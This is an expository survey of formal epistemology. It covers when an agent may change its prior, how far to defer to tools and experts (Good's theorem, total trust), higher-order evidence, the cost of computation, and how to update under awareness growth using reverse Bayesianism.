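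Ye applies the same reasoning to priors. In the example, an agent has a credence of 1/2 in each of two worlds. God tells the agent that it will learn which world is actual if it first changes its credences to 1/3 and 2/3. Ye adds the Brier scores for the two times and calculates all expectations from the agent's original credences.

| Choice | Expected score now | Expected score later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
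| Keep 1/2 and 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Change to 1/3 and 2/3 | −5/9 | 0 | −5/9 |

Changing the prior adds 1/18 to the agent's loss at first, as the accuracy argument predicts, but subtracts 1/2 from it later. The agent should therefore change its prior, even by that prior's own standards.

Suppose the change gives the agent only some chance of learning the truth, and that otherwise the agent stays at 1/3 and 2/3 and expects to score −5/9 a second time. The change is still worth making if the chance is above 1/5. If the agent could go back to its old credences after learning nothing, a chance above 1/9 would be enough. But once it has the new credences, it expects going back to lower its score by 1/18, so it has no reason to do so based on present accuracy. An agent that plans a temporary change may therefore need to arrange the return in advance.

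By the total score, an agent can prefer credences other than its own. Ye argues that this is compatible with requiring strictly proper measures, because the requirement applies to measures of how accurate a set of credences is, considered as an abstract set of numbers. The total also depends on what happens because a particular agent has those credences at a particular time, which can differ from one agent to another.

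Ye describes two ways in which changing a prior can lead to new information in real life, where nobody reveals the truth in return for the change. Research on motivated reasoning has found that people are generally better at finding flaws in reasoning that goes against their beliefs, so someone who adopts a different prior may notice mistakes behind the old one that they couldn't see before. A change can also make a person more motivated to inquire. A scientist who is neutral about a theory may not bother to test it, whereas one who is confident in it may run experiments to confirm it and so find out whether it is true. Ye adds that pretending to be confident is sometimes not enough, so the scientist may have to actually adopt the new prior.

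Both of these depend on limitations of the agent. An agent that could examine its prior impartially, and would run every worthwhile experiment whatever it believed, would gain nothing from either. A reviewer of Ye's paper raised this point and asked why limited agents shouldn't simply aim to become ideally rational. Ye answers that it is still worth asking what is second best for agents that can't. The reviewer also doubted that people can change their priors at will, and Ye replies that they may be able to take steps that change them over time. Ye doesn't claim that a change always helps, and it is pointless if the agent has little time left, already has most of the relevant information, or will get the same information whatever it believes.

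### Credences that don't fit the evidence

Evidentialists, who hold that an agent's credences should fit its evidence, can object that nothing Ye's agent has learned supports the credences of 1/3 and 2/3 it adopts. Ye replies that the argument is addressed only to epistemic consequentialists, who judge a change of prior by its expected accuracy. Ye also replies that the agent can still satisfy what Ye calls "dynamic evidentialism", on which an agent may sometimes depart from its evidence but should do so less and less often as its inquiry goes on. As the agent learns more, there is less information worth finding, so it has fewer reasons to change its prior in order to find it. Ye compares this to a common algorithm in reinforcement learning, in which a system that learns by trial and error sometimes tries an action at random, but does so less often as it gains experience.

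This second reply is unlikely to satisfy a strict evidentialist, who objects to every departure, however few there are. It also relies on later information being good enough to correct the credences the agent adopted earlier. A scientist who becomes overconfident in a theory to test it may then interpret the results too favourably.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves has described cases in which the trade looks much worse. In one from 2013, Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child playing on the grass. More children in a nearby summerhouse can read her mind. If she becomes certain that there is no child on the grass, they will all come out to play. If she is certain that there is one, each will come out with a chance of one half. Suppose there are ten children in the summerhouse. If Emily believes what she sees, her best credence about each of them is 1/2, which gets a Brier score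 of −1/2, for a total of −5. If she denies what she sees, she scores −2 for that belief but can be certain, and right, about the other ten, so her total is −2.

Philosophers call an offer like this an epistemic bribe. Most people think that Emily should go on believing that there is a child in front of her, however much accuracy she could gain on other questions. Yet Ye's agent also adopts a less accurate credence for what it will get in return. Emily, though, has overwhelming evidence for the belief she gives up, and she gains accuracy on unrelated questions by making their answers easier to predict. Ye's agent gains evidence about the same question on which it changed its credences, and ends up with credences that fit this evidence. But these differences don't enter Ye's calculation, which favours taking the bribe if it adds up all of Emily's scores.

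Someone who wants to allow Ye's cases and forbid Emily's therefore needs a principle besides total accuracy, such as a requirement that the agent gain new evidence about the question at issue. Giving up consequentialism would exclude both sets of cases. The philosopher Carr notes that this kind of consequentialism also raises problems for accuracy arguments for conditionalization and the laws of probability, and argues that those arguments succeed only on a nonconsequentialist theory. The accuracy argument against changing priors seems to need such a theory too, because it leaves out the effects of having a credence.

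In both cases, the agent's reason for the change has little to do with the merits of the new credences. God could have asked Ye's agent to change its credences to 2/3 and 1/3 instead, and the totals would have been the same, so the agent has a reason to adopt the new prior but no reason to think it is closer to the truth. By contrast, someone who sees flaws in an old prior has a reason to doubt it, but that reason comes after the change and doesn't by itself show that the new prior is better.

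### If more than one prior is rational

The uniqueness thesis would leave an agent with only one prior it could rationally hold. In *Plausible Permissivism*, Titelbaum and Kopec reject this thesis and defend permissivism, the view that agents with the same evidence can rationally disagree. They hold that evidence that doesn't logically settle a question supports an answer only relative to some set of evidential standards. Titelbaum's reason involves the invented colour "grue". Something is grue if people first observe it before a certain future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue. To predict that emeralds first observed after that date will be green rather than blue, an agent must already prefer green to grue as a guide. It can't learn this preference from the emeralds, because it needs the preference to learn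 anything from them. Kopec's reason is that agents can have different epistemic goals, and so may do best with different ways of forming beliefs.

Permissivism allows an agent to have either of two equally rational priors, but it doesn't follow that the agent may switch between them without a reason. The accuracy argument still applies to an agent that already has one of them. An agent with a credence of 0.2 in rain expects a move to 0.4 to increase its inaccuracy by 2 × (0.2)² = 0.08. If it moves anyway, it then expects moving back to increase its inaccuracy by the same amount. Switching back and forth can also lose the agent money, if it pays 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and sells the bet the next day for 20 cents. Meacham considers it a drawback of one version of ur-prior conditionalization that it would let an agent alternate between equally good priors in this way.

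An agent can have a reason to change its prior without new evidence about the question. Meacham's scientist, who comes to value unification over simplicity, has such a reason, and so does Ye's agent. On Kopec's view, a change in an agent's epistemic goals might be another. Permissivism makes changing a prior easier to defend, because the agent doesn't have to show that its old prior was irrational.

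Most permissivists also don't have to accept every prior. Titelbaum and Kopec quote an example from the philosopher Patrick Suppes about someone who has bought grapes from the same shop fifteen times and never got rotten ones. Suppes would call it unreasonable for this person, knowing nothing else, to give a probability of 2/3 to the next grapes being rotten, but he could not say which probability would be best. A moderate permissivist can similarly reject priors that expect the opposite of past patterns, or that allow no learning from experience, and still accept many others. An agent with one of the rejected priors ought to change it, but it won't discover this by calculating expected accuracy, because the calculation would use the faulty prior.

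## When should an agent expect another procedure to judge better than its own?

The accuracy argument for keeping a prior compares an agent's credences only with other fixed credences. It doesn't cover someone who uses a calculator, because that person plans to accept whatever answer it gives rather than choosing one in advance.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in a hard arithmetical claim, such as the claim that a particular large number has an even number of prime factors. Its penalty is the squared distance between its credence and the truth, which is half its Brier score without the minus sign. A credence of 0.5 therefore gets a penalty of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. The agent can also run a tool that outputs either 0.9 or 0.1, and it thinks the two outputs are equally likely. The tool is calibrated, so 90 per cent of the claims it gives 0.9 are true, and 10 per cent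 of the claims it gives 0.1 are true.

| Credence the agent adopts | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.5, its own | 0.25 |
| 0.9, without running the tool | 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41 |
| 0.1, without running the tool | 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41 |
| Whatever the tool outputs | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 |

The agent expects the tool to do much better than it would, even though it expects each of the tool's possible answers, taken alone, to be worse than its own. It expects to gain 0.16 by switching, so it should switch if the downside, in the same units, is below 0.16. For any calibrated tool, the expected gain equals the average squared distance between the tool's output and the agent's own credence, here 0.4². A calibrated tool that always output 0.5, the agent's own credence, would therefore give no gain.

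The calculation treats arithmetic as another subject the agent is ignorant about. A strict Bayesian could object that the laws of probability require certainty about every arithmetical truth, but no real agent can meet that requirement.

In *A modesty proposal*, Carr (2019) calls an option like the tool a "credal gamble", because the agent does not know which credences it will end up with. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace introduced such options into the accuracy debate. They allowed only gambles that depend on the agent's evidence, excluding the gamble of believing whatever is true, which nobody can carry out. They proved that, among the allowed gambles, an agent expects conditionalizing on what it learns to be the most accurate.

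An ideal agent would therefore treat the tool's output as evidence and conditionalize on it, rather than replace its own procedure with the tool. If the tool is calibrated, both approaches give the same result. But suppose the tool still outputs 0.9 or 0.1 and is on the correct side of 0.5 only 70 per cent of the time. An agent that adopts its outputs expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than before. An agent that conditionalizes moves to 0.7 or 0.3 and expects a penalty of 0.21. Adopting the tool makes sense mainly when the agent lacks the resources to work out how to update on each output, or has to commit itself before seeing any.

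### Good's theorem

The usual argument for seeking information is about making better decisions rather than forming more accurate beliefs. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by making a free observation before it chooses. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence when one based on less is just as correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

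The agent with the umbrella illustrates the proof. It has a credence of 0.2 in rain, and gets a utility of 10 from having an umbrella in the rain and 3 from going without one on a dry day. Suppose it can hear a forecast that predicts rain on 80 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of dry ones. Each cell below gives the part of a choice's expected utility that comes from days with a given forecast.

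| Choice | Forecast of rain | Forecast of no rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 1.60 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Leave it at home | 0.24 | 2.16 | 2.40 |
| Listen, then choose | 1.60 | 2.16 | 3.76 |

An agent that ignores the forecast has to take one of the first two rows as a whole. An agent that listens can take the larger figure from each column, and the sum of the largest figures in the columns can never be less than the largest row total. If f(j, k) is the contribution of act j when the observation is k, then

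Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal only when the same act is best whatever the agent observes. Good extended the argument to evidence an agent already has by treating that evidence as a record the agent can consult without giving anything up.

The theorem applies only if the observation does not affect the events on which the acts' success depends, the agent conditionalizes on what it learns and then chooses the best act, and the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the last condition can fail, using a case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can tell the position only to within one step, so if the hand is at 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so their credence in "even"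 rises to 2/3 when the hand is at an odd number. Their credence in "odd" rises in the same way when it is at an even number.

Now suppose bets on "odd" and "even" each cost 60 cents and pay $1. Before looking, the agent would buy neither. It knows in advance that after looking it will buy the losing bet, wherever the hand is, so it should refuse to look. It can't correct for the effect afterwards, because it can't tell exactly which evidence it has received. Some philosophers reply that people can always tell what their evidence is, which would rescue the theorem. Ahmed and Salow think this is far from obvious. They instead recommend making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and looking only when that is a way of doing so.

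### Total trust

The person watching the clock should expect a glance to improve their judgement of roughly where the hand points, but not of whether the number is odd. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask what an agent must think of an expert to prefer the expert's credences to its own for every decision. Their "expert" can be a person, a body of evidence or the objective chances, and it could also be a procedure the agent is considering adopting.

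Reflection, the principle that an agent should adopt an expert's credences on learning them, is too strict a test of whether the expert judges better. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of A and B, while the expert has a credence of 0.9 in A if A is true and 0.2 in A if B is true. On learning that the expert's credence is 0.9, the agent should become certain of A, which violates Reflection. But in both cases the expert's credence is closer to the truth than the agent's original 0.5, so the agent has good reason to let the expert decide.

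Dorst and colleagues propose a condition they call total trust. An agent totally trusts an expert if, for every quantity X and every number t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

where E is the agent's own expectation. The quantity might be tomorrow's rainfall or the profit from a bet, and a proposition counts as a quantity that equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. In words, on learning that the expert's estimate is at least t, the agent's estimate should be at least t too.

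"Deference Done Better" proves that an agent totally trusts an expert exactly when, in every decision problem, the agent expects the expert's choice to be at least as good as any option it could pick itself. One half of the proof is easy to follow. If total trust fails, there is some quantity X and some number t such that the agent would estimate X below t even after learning that the expert's estimate was at least t. Suppose the choice is between receiving X and receiving a fixed sum slightly below t. The expert will take X when its estimate is at least t, so the agent expects to do better by always taking the fixed sum.

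Total trust is a stricter test than average accuracy. Suppose the arithmetic tool, which outputs 0.9 or 0.1, favours the right answer 85 per cent of the time. Its expected penalty is 0.13, about half the agent's 0.25. But when the tool outputs 0.9, the agent should have a credence of only 0.85, so total trust fails. If someone offers a bet that costs 88 cents and pays $1 if the claim is true, an agent that lets the tool decide will accept whenever the output is 0.9 and, by its original credences, lose an average of 3 cents each time. Dorst and colleagues find that total trust requires an agent to expect the expert's estimates of every quantity to be at least as accurate as its own, on every measure in a broad class of strictly proper ones.

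Trusting an expert's probabilities is not enough either. Dorst had conjectured that an agent would prefer an expert's decisions if the agent met the same kind of condition for propositions only, including the probability of one proposition given another. Husic and Fitelson found a counterexample with three possible worlds and a bet that pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third.

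| Whose credences | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| The expert's, if world 1 is actual | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| The expert's, if world 2 is actual | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| The expert's, if world 3 is actual | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The agent satisfies the weaker condition for every pair of propositions. But the expert would accept the bet in all three worlds, so the agent learns nothing from the expert's acceptance and still expects to lose 0.26.

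An agent that switches procedures is also safe from a Dutch book if and only if it totally trusts the new procedure. Without total trust, somebody can construct a pair of decisions, with options fixed in advance, that guarantees the agent a loss across the switch.

Few experts deserve trust on everything. As Dorst and colleagues put it, people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. An agent can likewise hand its arithmetic to a tool and keep the rest of its procedure. When trust covers only some questions, the expert can even be overconfident at times. One of their examples has four equally likely cases. In one, a claim is true and the expert is certain it is true. In another, the claim is false and the expert is certain it is false. In the other two, the expert has a credence of 0.6 in the claim, which is true in only one of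 them. An agent that learned the expert's credence was exactly 0.6 should settle on 0.5. But if it learned only that the credence was at least 0.6, it should settle on 2/3, so it can still trust the expert about that claim. The LessWrong post *local trust* points out that in such cases the agent has to decide whether to delegate before it hears the expert's credences.

### Doubting one's own reasoning

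The agent in these examples uses its own credences to judge the expert, but it may get evidence that its own reasoning is faulty. Philosophers call evidence about a person's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation "higher-order evidence" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Higher-Order Evidence*). In the standard case, from Elga's *Lucky to be rational* (2008), a pilot does some tricky calculations and becomes confident that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then realizes that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair reasoning without the person noticing. Elga argues that she should become much less confident, even if she is unaffected and her calculation was flawless.

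Elga limits this conclusion to evidence that people have broken their own standards. Suppose a scholar tosses a coin to choose between Harvard and Oxford, and each university teaches different standards of reasoning, which its students then apply perfectly. According to Elga, the scholar need not lose confidence on learning that the coin decided what they now believe. Elga admits that at least one set of standards must be wrong, but thinks this raises no worry beyond the general sceptical one that a coherent set of beliefs might be unjustified. If Elga is right, an agent has a reason to repair any fault it finds in how it runs its algorithm, but no special reason to replace its ur-prior if it learns only that the ur-prior came from luck.

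Calibrationists hold that the pilot's confidence should match the reliability she can expect of her reasoning. In the version of the case in Schoenfield's *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (2014), pilots at her altitude reach the conclusion that their evidence entails only 50 per cent of the time. Their average penalty would be about 0.45 if they were all 95 per cent confident in their answers, and 0.25 if they all returned to 50 per cent.

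A standard Bayesian calculation supports the opposite conclusion. Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025) considers what an ideally rational pilot would think before take-off. She would already know how strongly each possible set of gauge readings supports having enough fuel, and the later state of her brain doesn't affect that support. If she conditionalizes on both the readings and the warning, she stays confident. This calculation assumes that she interprets the gauges correctly, whereas the calibrationist average includes the pilots who don't. An agent choosing a procedure for itself needs the calibrationist kind of calculation, because the agent's results will reflect any mistakes it makes when running the procedure.

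One way to reconcile the two is for the pilot to treat her own reasoning as an instrument. Suppose her prior credence in a claim is p, and an instrument gives the right reading with probability r whether the claim is true or false. When it indicates that the claim is true, her credence should become

pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

With p = 0.5 and r = 0.9, this is 0.9. If she then learns that r is only 0.5, it returns to p. This calculation works well for a faulty thermometer or poor colour vision. Schoenfield argues that it fails if the instrument is supposed to detect what the pilot's evidence supports. She would have to start out undecided about whether the gauge readings support the conclusion that she has enough fuel. But if she ought to be undecided, the readings alone support neither answer, and she should know that her later judgement that they support one is false.

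Schoenfield suggests that the pilot is instead uncertain about what she would conclude after careful thought. The pilot bases her immediate opinion on the result of her reasoning, as she would on an expert's view, until she learns about the hypoxia. On this account she resembles the agent with the arithmetic tool, except that her tool is her own calculation. The account describes people with limited reasoning ability, and Schoenfield doesn't offer it as a theory of ideal rationality.

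In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) doubts that such warnings always make it irrational to keep a belief. If they did, a rational person would have to follow the correct rules for forming beliefs and also a rule to give up any belief that faces strong evidence that it is flawed. These rules can conflict. Suppose someone learns that they have taken a drug that makes them likely to conditionalize badly while everything seems normal. They ought to conditionalize on this news, but the news is also a reason to distrust the resulting credences. A single rule that covered every such case would have to anticipate doubts about its own application, and doubts about those doubts, until it was too complex to guide anyone. Lasonen-Aarnio also finds problems with ranking the rules and with accepting that people sometimes face real dilemmas. She concludes that a belief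 can be rational even when there seems to be strong evidence that it is not.

Her conclusion is about which beliefs are rational, and it does not settle whether the pilot should ask someone else to check the fuel. The value the pilot places on a check depends on how much she doubts herself. If her credence is p, she expects a penalty of p(1 − p), which a perfect check would remove. The check is worth about 0.05 to her at a credence of 0.95, and 0.25 at 0.5. A pilot who ignores the warning will therefore undervalue a check that could save her.

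Accuracy-first epistemologists, who try to derive every norm of rational belief from the pursuit of accuracy, find self-doubt especially hard to accommodate. Carr considers doubts about which ur-prior is rational, which update rule is rational, and what one's evidence is. On the accuracy-first view, the rational ur-priors are those that satisfy the right decision rule. Richard Pettigrew, for example, argues for the ur-prior with the best worst-case accuracy score, which gives every basic possibility equal credence. An ideally rational agent knows the decision rule, the measure of accuracy and everything that follows from them, so it can deduce which ur-priors are rational and has no room for doubt about this. Carr thinks the same reasoning rules out doubt about the update rule.

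The accuracy-first approach can accommodate doubt about one's evidence a little more easily than the other two doubts. In Greaves and Wallace's framework, the person watching the unmarked clock would expect the most accuracy from becoming certain of the hand's exact position, even though a glance is too imprecise to show it. Carr proposes a framework that separates the evidence a person receives from facts about which evidence they have in each possible world. The viewer can then divide their credence equally among three positions and be only one third confident of what their evidence is. Carr presents this as a first step and allows that the accuracy-first approach may be unable to accommodate the other two doubts, which might show that the approach itself is untenable. Those two doubts matter most to an agent wondering whether to replace its procedure. But Carr's argument against them assumes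 that the agent knows every consequence of what it knows. An agent that hasn't worked out which procedure is best can be unsure about it, just as it can be unsure about a large number's factors before working them out.

### The cost of working it out

An agent also has to decide how much effort to spend finding out whether another procedure judges better than its own. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated computations as actions and measured the value of a computation by its effect on what the agent then does. Its net value is the expected utility of the act the agent would choose after the computation, minus that of the act it would choose now, minus the utility lost by using time and resources on the computation.

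For the agent with the umbrella, the forecast is worth 3.76 − 2.4 = 1.36, so the agent should work it out if the disadvantage of doing so is smaller. Taking the umbrella is better only when the chance of rain is above 3/13, or about 0.23. A calculation that could only move the agent's credence from 0.2 to 0.15 or 0.22 would make the credence more accurate on average, but it would be worth nothing here because it could not change the decision.

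An agent that values accuracy for its own sake can make the same calculation. Suppose it subtracts 0.05 for running the arithmetic tool, which leaves a net gain of 0.11, and would subtract a further 0.10 for a longer run that gives calibrated outputs of 0.99 or 0.01. The longer run would reduce the expected penalty from 0.09 to about 0.01. That gain of 0.08 is less than the 0.10 subtracted, so the agent should stop after the short run.

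The agent has to estimate what a computation will achieve before running it, and making the estimate also takes time. It could first consider whether the estimate is worth making, but then it would have to ask whether considering that is worthwhile. An agent that insisted on justifying every step this way would never act.

Russell and Wefald's agents avoid an endless regress of calculating what to calculate by following a simple rule without first calculating whether to follow it. The agent considers only single steps of computation and estimates the value of each from its experience with similar problems. It runs the step with the highest net value, and acts once no step has positive net value. The rule is short-sighted, because two calculations that could not change the decision separately might change it together. An agent can correct for this by looking further ahead, but each decision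 about what to compute then takes more computation. A similar regress might seem to threaten people who treat their reasoning as an instrument, since they would need another instrument to interpret the first. Schoenfield gives a related answer, that people can treat difficult reasoning as an instrument without treating every inference as one.

An agent can also examine its procedures in advance, so that one examination serves many problems. If testing the arithmetic tool brings a one-time loss of 20 and each later use brings a net gain of 0.11, the total gains exceed the loss after 182 uses, provided the tool passes. An agent that expects only a few arithmetic questions should keep guessing, even if it is fairly sure the tool is better.

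## What should an agent do about a possibility its prior left out?

An agent can use its credences to judge a calculator or a forecaster because it has some idea of how accurate each one is, but it has no such idea about a possibility that has never occurred to it. Philosophers and economists call it awareness growth when an agent starts to consider a new possibility, as scientists do when they formulate a new theory.

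Conditionalization adjusts an agent's old credence in a hypothesis, so it gives no guidance on a new hypothesis, which has no old credence to adjust. Treating the missing credence as zero would rule the hypothesis out permanently. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022) points out that a physicist who did this on first hearing of general relativity could never come to believe it. Zero also misdescribes the agent's state of mind. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) notes that someone with a credence of zero in an event would willingly bet everything they own against it, whereas someone who has never thought of the event has no such confidence.

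An agent can plan how to respond to each piece of evidence it might receive, but it can't prepare for a particular idea it hasn't had yet. As Pettigrew explains in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, considering a specific new possibility already means being aware of it. An agent that binds itself to a plan early therefore risks later discovering something that would have changed the plan. *Open-minded updatelessness* discusses such commitments.

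### Keeping the old ratios

The best known proposal comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. If an agent becomes aware of something new and learns nothing else, the ratios between its old credences should stay the same. For old possibilities A and B, with P for the credences before and P⁺ for those after,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

In an example from Pettigrew, someone wonders about their friend Jan's politics and considers only whether Jan is liberal, centrist or conservative. They then learn the concept of a leftist, which fits none of the three options. Suppose they give this new option a credence of 1/4. That leaves 3/4 for the old options, so they multiply each old credence by 3/4.

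| Jan is a | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 3/12 | 3/16 |
| Centrist | 2/12 | 2/16 |
| Conservative | 7/12 | 7/16 |
| Leftist | none | 4/16 |

The person's credences in the old options stay in the ratio 3 : 2 : 7 throughout. If the person later learns that Jan isn't a leftist, conditionalization restores their original credences.

The rule doesn't determine the 1/4. A credence of 1/100 in "leftist" would preserve the ratios equally well, but the choice affects later updates. Suppose the person hears Jan make a remark that is ten times as likely from a leftist as from anyone else. Starting from 1/4, their credence that Jan is a leftist rises to 10/13, or about 77 per cent. Starting from 1/100, it rises to about 9 per cent. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add an assumption to narrow the choice.

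An agent can also find a probability for the new possibility by going back to its ur-prior, as the agent watching the alternating coin did when it gave alternation a prior chance of one in a million. This leaves the ratios among the old hypotheses unchanged, because the flips bear on each of them as before. The agent still has to choose the prior chance, but the choice hardly matters here, since one in a billion would also have left it almost certain of alternation.

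### When the ratios should change

Adding "leftist" expands the list of options. An agent can also refine its list by dividing an option it already had. For example, someone who expects a cloudy day might realise that a cloudy day could be humid or not. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) describes a case that combines the two.

A guest is staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and has a credence of 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, they also have a credence of 0.5 that the singer is a tenant. Then they realize there might be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism requires the credences in "Bob" and "a tenant" to keep their ratio of 1:1. But the credence in "a tenant" is now the credence in Bob plus the credence in the other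 tenant, so the guest's credence that the other tenant is singing must be zero.

Applying the rule only to options that exclude each other doesn't help. "Landlord" and "a tenant" exclude each other and cover every case, so both stay at 0.5. "Landlord" and "Bob" also exclude each other, so Bob stays at 0.5 too, which again leaves no probability for anyone else.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give counterexamples of another kind. Someone who was told that their partner would be working late sees the partner enter their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. This suggestion makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, so the ratio between those two probabilities should change. Steele and Stefánsson therefore keep the ratio between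 two old possibilities only where the new one is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison. In Mahtani's statement of their condition, this holds if the new possibility excludes both old ones, or if supposing it true would leave their ratio unchanged. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the original rule differently, by allowing a discovery to eliminate some of the old possibilities.

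The restricted rule gives a sensible answer about the singer. If another tenant is singing, then neither the landlord nor Bob is, so those two must stay equally probable, but "a tenant" may become more probable relative to "landlord". The guest could move to 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for another tenant. Mahtani then tells a different story with the same structure. Someone about to see a fair ten pence coin tossed thinks that the tails side always shows a lion. They then discover that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

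| Case | First option | Familiar version of the second | New version of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, restricted rule | Landlord 0.4 | Bob 0.4 | Other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin, restricted rule | Heads 0.4 | Lion 0.4 | Stonehenge 0.2 |
| Coin, sensible answer | Heads 0.5 | Lion 0.3 | Stonehenge 0.2 |

Under the restricted rule, an agent that learns about a design on the tails side of a fair coin should become more confident that the coin will land tails. Steele and Stefánsson didn't design their condition for cases that are part expansion and part refinement, but such cases are common. Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction could handle both stories, because they have the same logical form but need different answers.

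Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. A guest on a first visit to what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, but an old friend who knew the flat well would be astonished. If the guest had some credence in another tenant all along, they can update by ordinary conditionalization on evidence that brings the possibility to mind, such as an unfamiliar voice. This doesn't explain what should happen when the idea occurs to them without new evidence. Mahtani regards that as part of a general problem for Bayesians, who also struggle to explain why a philosopher may change their mind just by seeing how three familiar propositions are related.

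Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, tries to save the rule by dividing the process into two stages. The agent first matches its old propositions to its new ones, and only then assigns credences. The guest's old 0.5, for instance, could carry over to "Bob" or to "a tenant", which meant the same to the guest before but no longer do. Once the agent has settled this, a reformulated reverse Bayesianism can handle cases like Mahtani's. Roussos recommends that the agent disturb as little of its earlier reasoning as possible, but the formal model leaves the matching to the agent, so much of the difficulty moves to the first stage.

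### How far the usual arguments reach

Pettigrew adapts six standard arguments for conditionalization to see whether they can settle how credences should change when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility. The arguments form three pairs, each with one about practical payoffs and one about accuracy. All six support conditionalization as the rule for learning from evidence, but their conclusions about new possibilities differ.

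| What the agent should have | If it divides an old option | If it adds a new option |
|---|---|---|
| The plan with the best expected results | No constraint | No constraint |
| A plan that avoids a guaranteed loss | Old credences must be an average of the possible new ones | The same |
| The new credences that its old ones expect to do best | Keep the old credences | No constraint |

The first pair fails because an agent can't calculate the expected results of a plan without some view about how its awareness might grow, and it has none. The requirement from the second pair is very weak. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/2 that Jan is on the left. They could plan to lower it to 5/12 if they come to distinguish two kinds of left-winger, and to raise it to 7/12 if they come to distinguish two kinds of right-winger. Neither change has any rationale, but the two new credences average 1/2,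 so the plan meets the requirement.

The third pair does constrain an agent that refines its options, and Pettigrew thinks it constrains the agent too much. Suppose someone with a credence of 1/3 in each of "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" learns that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. They have no information about how common any of these views is, so they may reasonably move to 1/4 for each of the four, which raises their credence in "liberal" to 1/2. They would have divided their credences this way if they had known about all four from the start.

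The third pair of arguments uses the old prior to judge the new credences. Pettigrew replies that a prior has this authority only while a person still sees the world through it. An illness, a bereavement or a new idea can make someone stop seeing the world through their prior and ask whether to keep it. This usually affects only some of their opinions. Learning what a leftist is may make someone question their opinions about Jan's politics, but not about how many white rhinos remain.

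Sometimes the person has to change their credences. If their credence in each of the three original options is 1/3, they will pay £1 for each of three bets: one pays £3 if Jan is a liberal, one pays £3 if Jan is a centrist, and one pays £3 if Jan is a conservative. They break even if Jan is any of these and lose £3 if Jan is a leftist. They have no chance of a profit, though this isn't a Dutch book because the loss isn't certain. They couldn't have seen the problem before they thought of leftists.

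One objection to Pettigrew's view is that it also lets people swap one reasonable prior for another when they have neither learned nor thought of anything new. Suppose someone's credence in rain tomorrow moves from 0.2 to 0.4 for no reason. Their two Brier scores add up to −2 if it rains and −0.4 if it doesn't. A credence of 0.3 at both times would have scored better either way, with totals of −1.96 and −0.36. Pettigrew answers that by the time they consider the change, they have already held 0.2 for the first period, so they can no longer choose 0.3 at both times. Staying at 0.2 would score better than moving to 0.4 only if it doesn't rain.

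This answer shows that the change needn't be irrational, but gives no reason to make it. Pettigrew also holds that no norm determines when a prior should lose its authority, so he can't fault anyone for abandoning a prior too readily. He does say that people tend to abandon a prior when they realise they would have ended up with different credences if they had known of the new possibility from the beginning. Used as a test, this gives the right answer in both of Mahtani's stories. A guest who had known there might be another tenant would have given the landlord less than 0.5. Someone who had known about Stonehenge would still have given heads 0.5, because they knew the coin was fair.

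### "None of the above"

An agent could avoid some of these problems by reserving part of its credence for a catch-all hypothesis, which covers every possibility it hasn't thought of. The person wondering about Jan could have begun with 3/16, 2/16 and 7/16 for the three familiar options and 4/16 for "none of the above". After learning the concept of a leftist, they could then have divided the 4/16 without changing the other figures.

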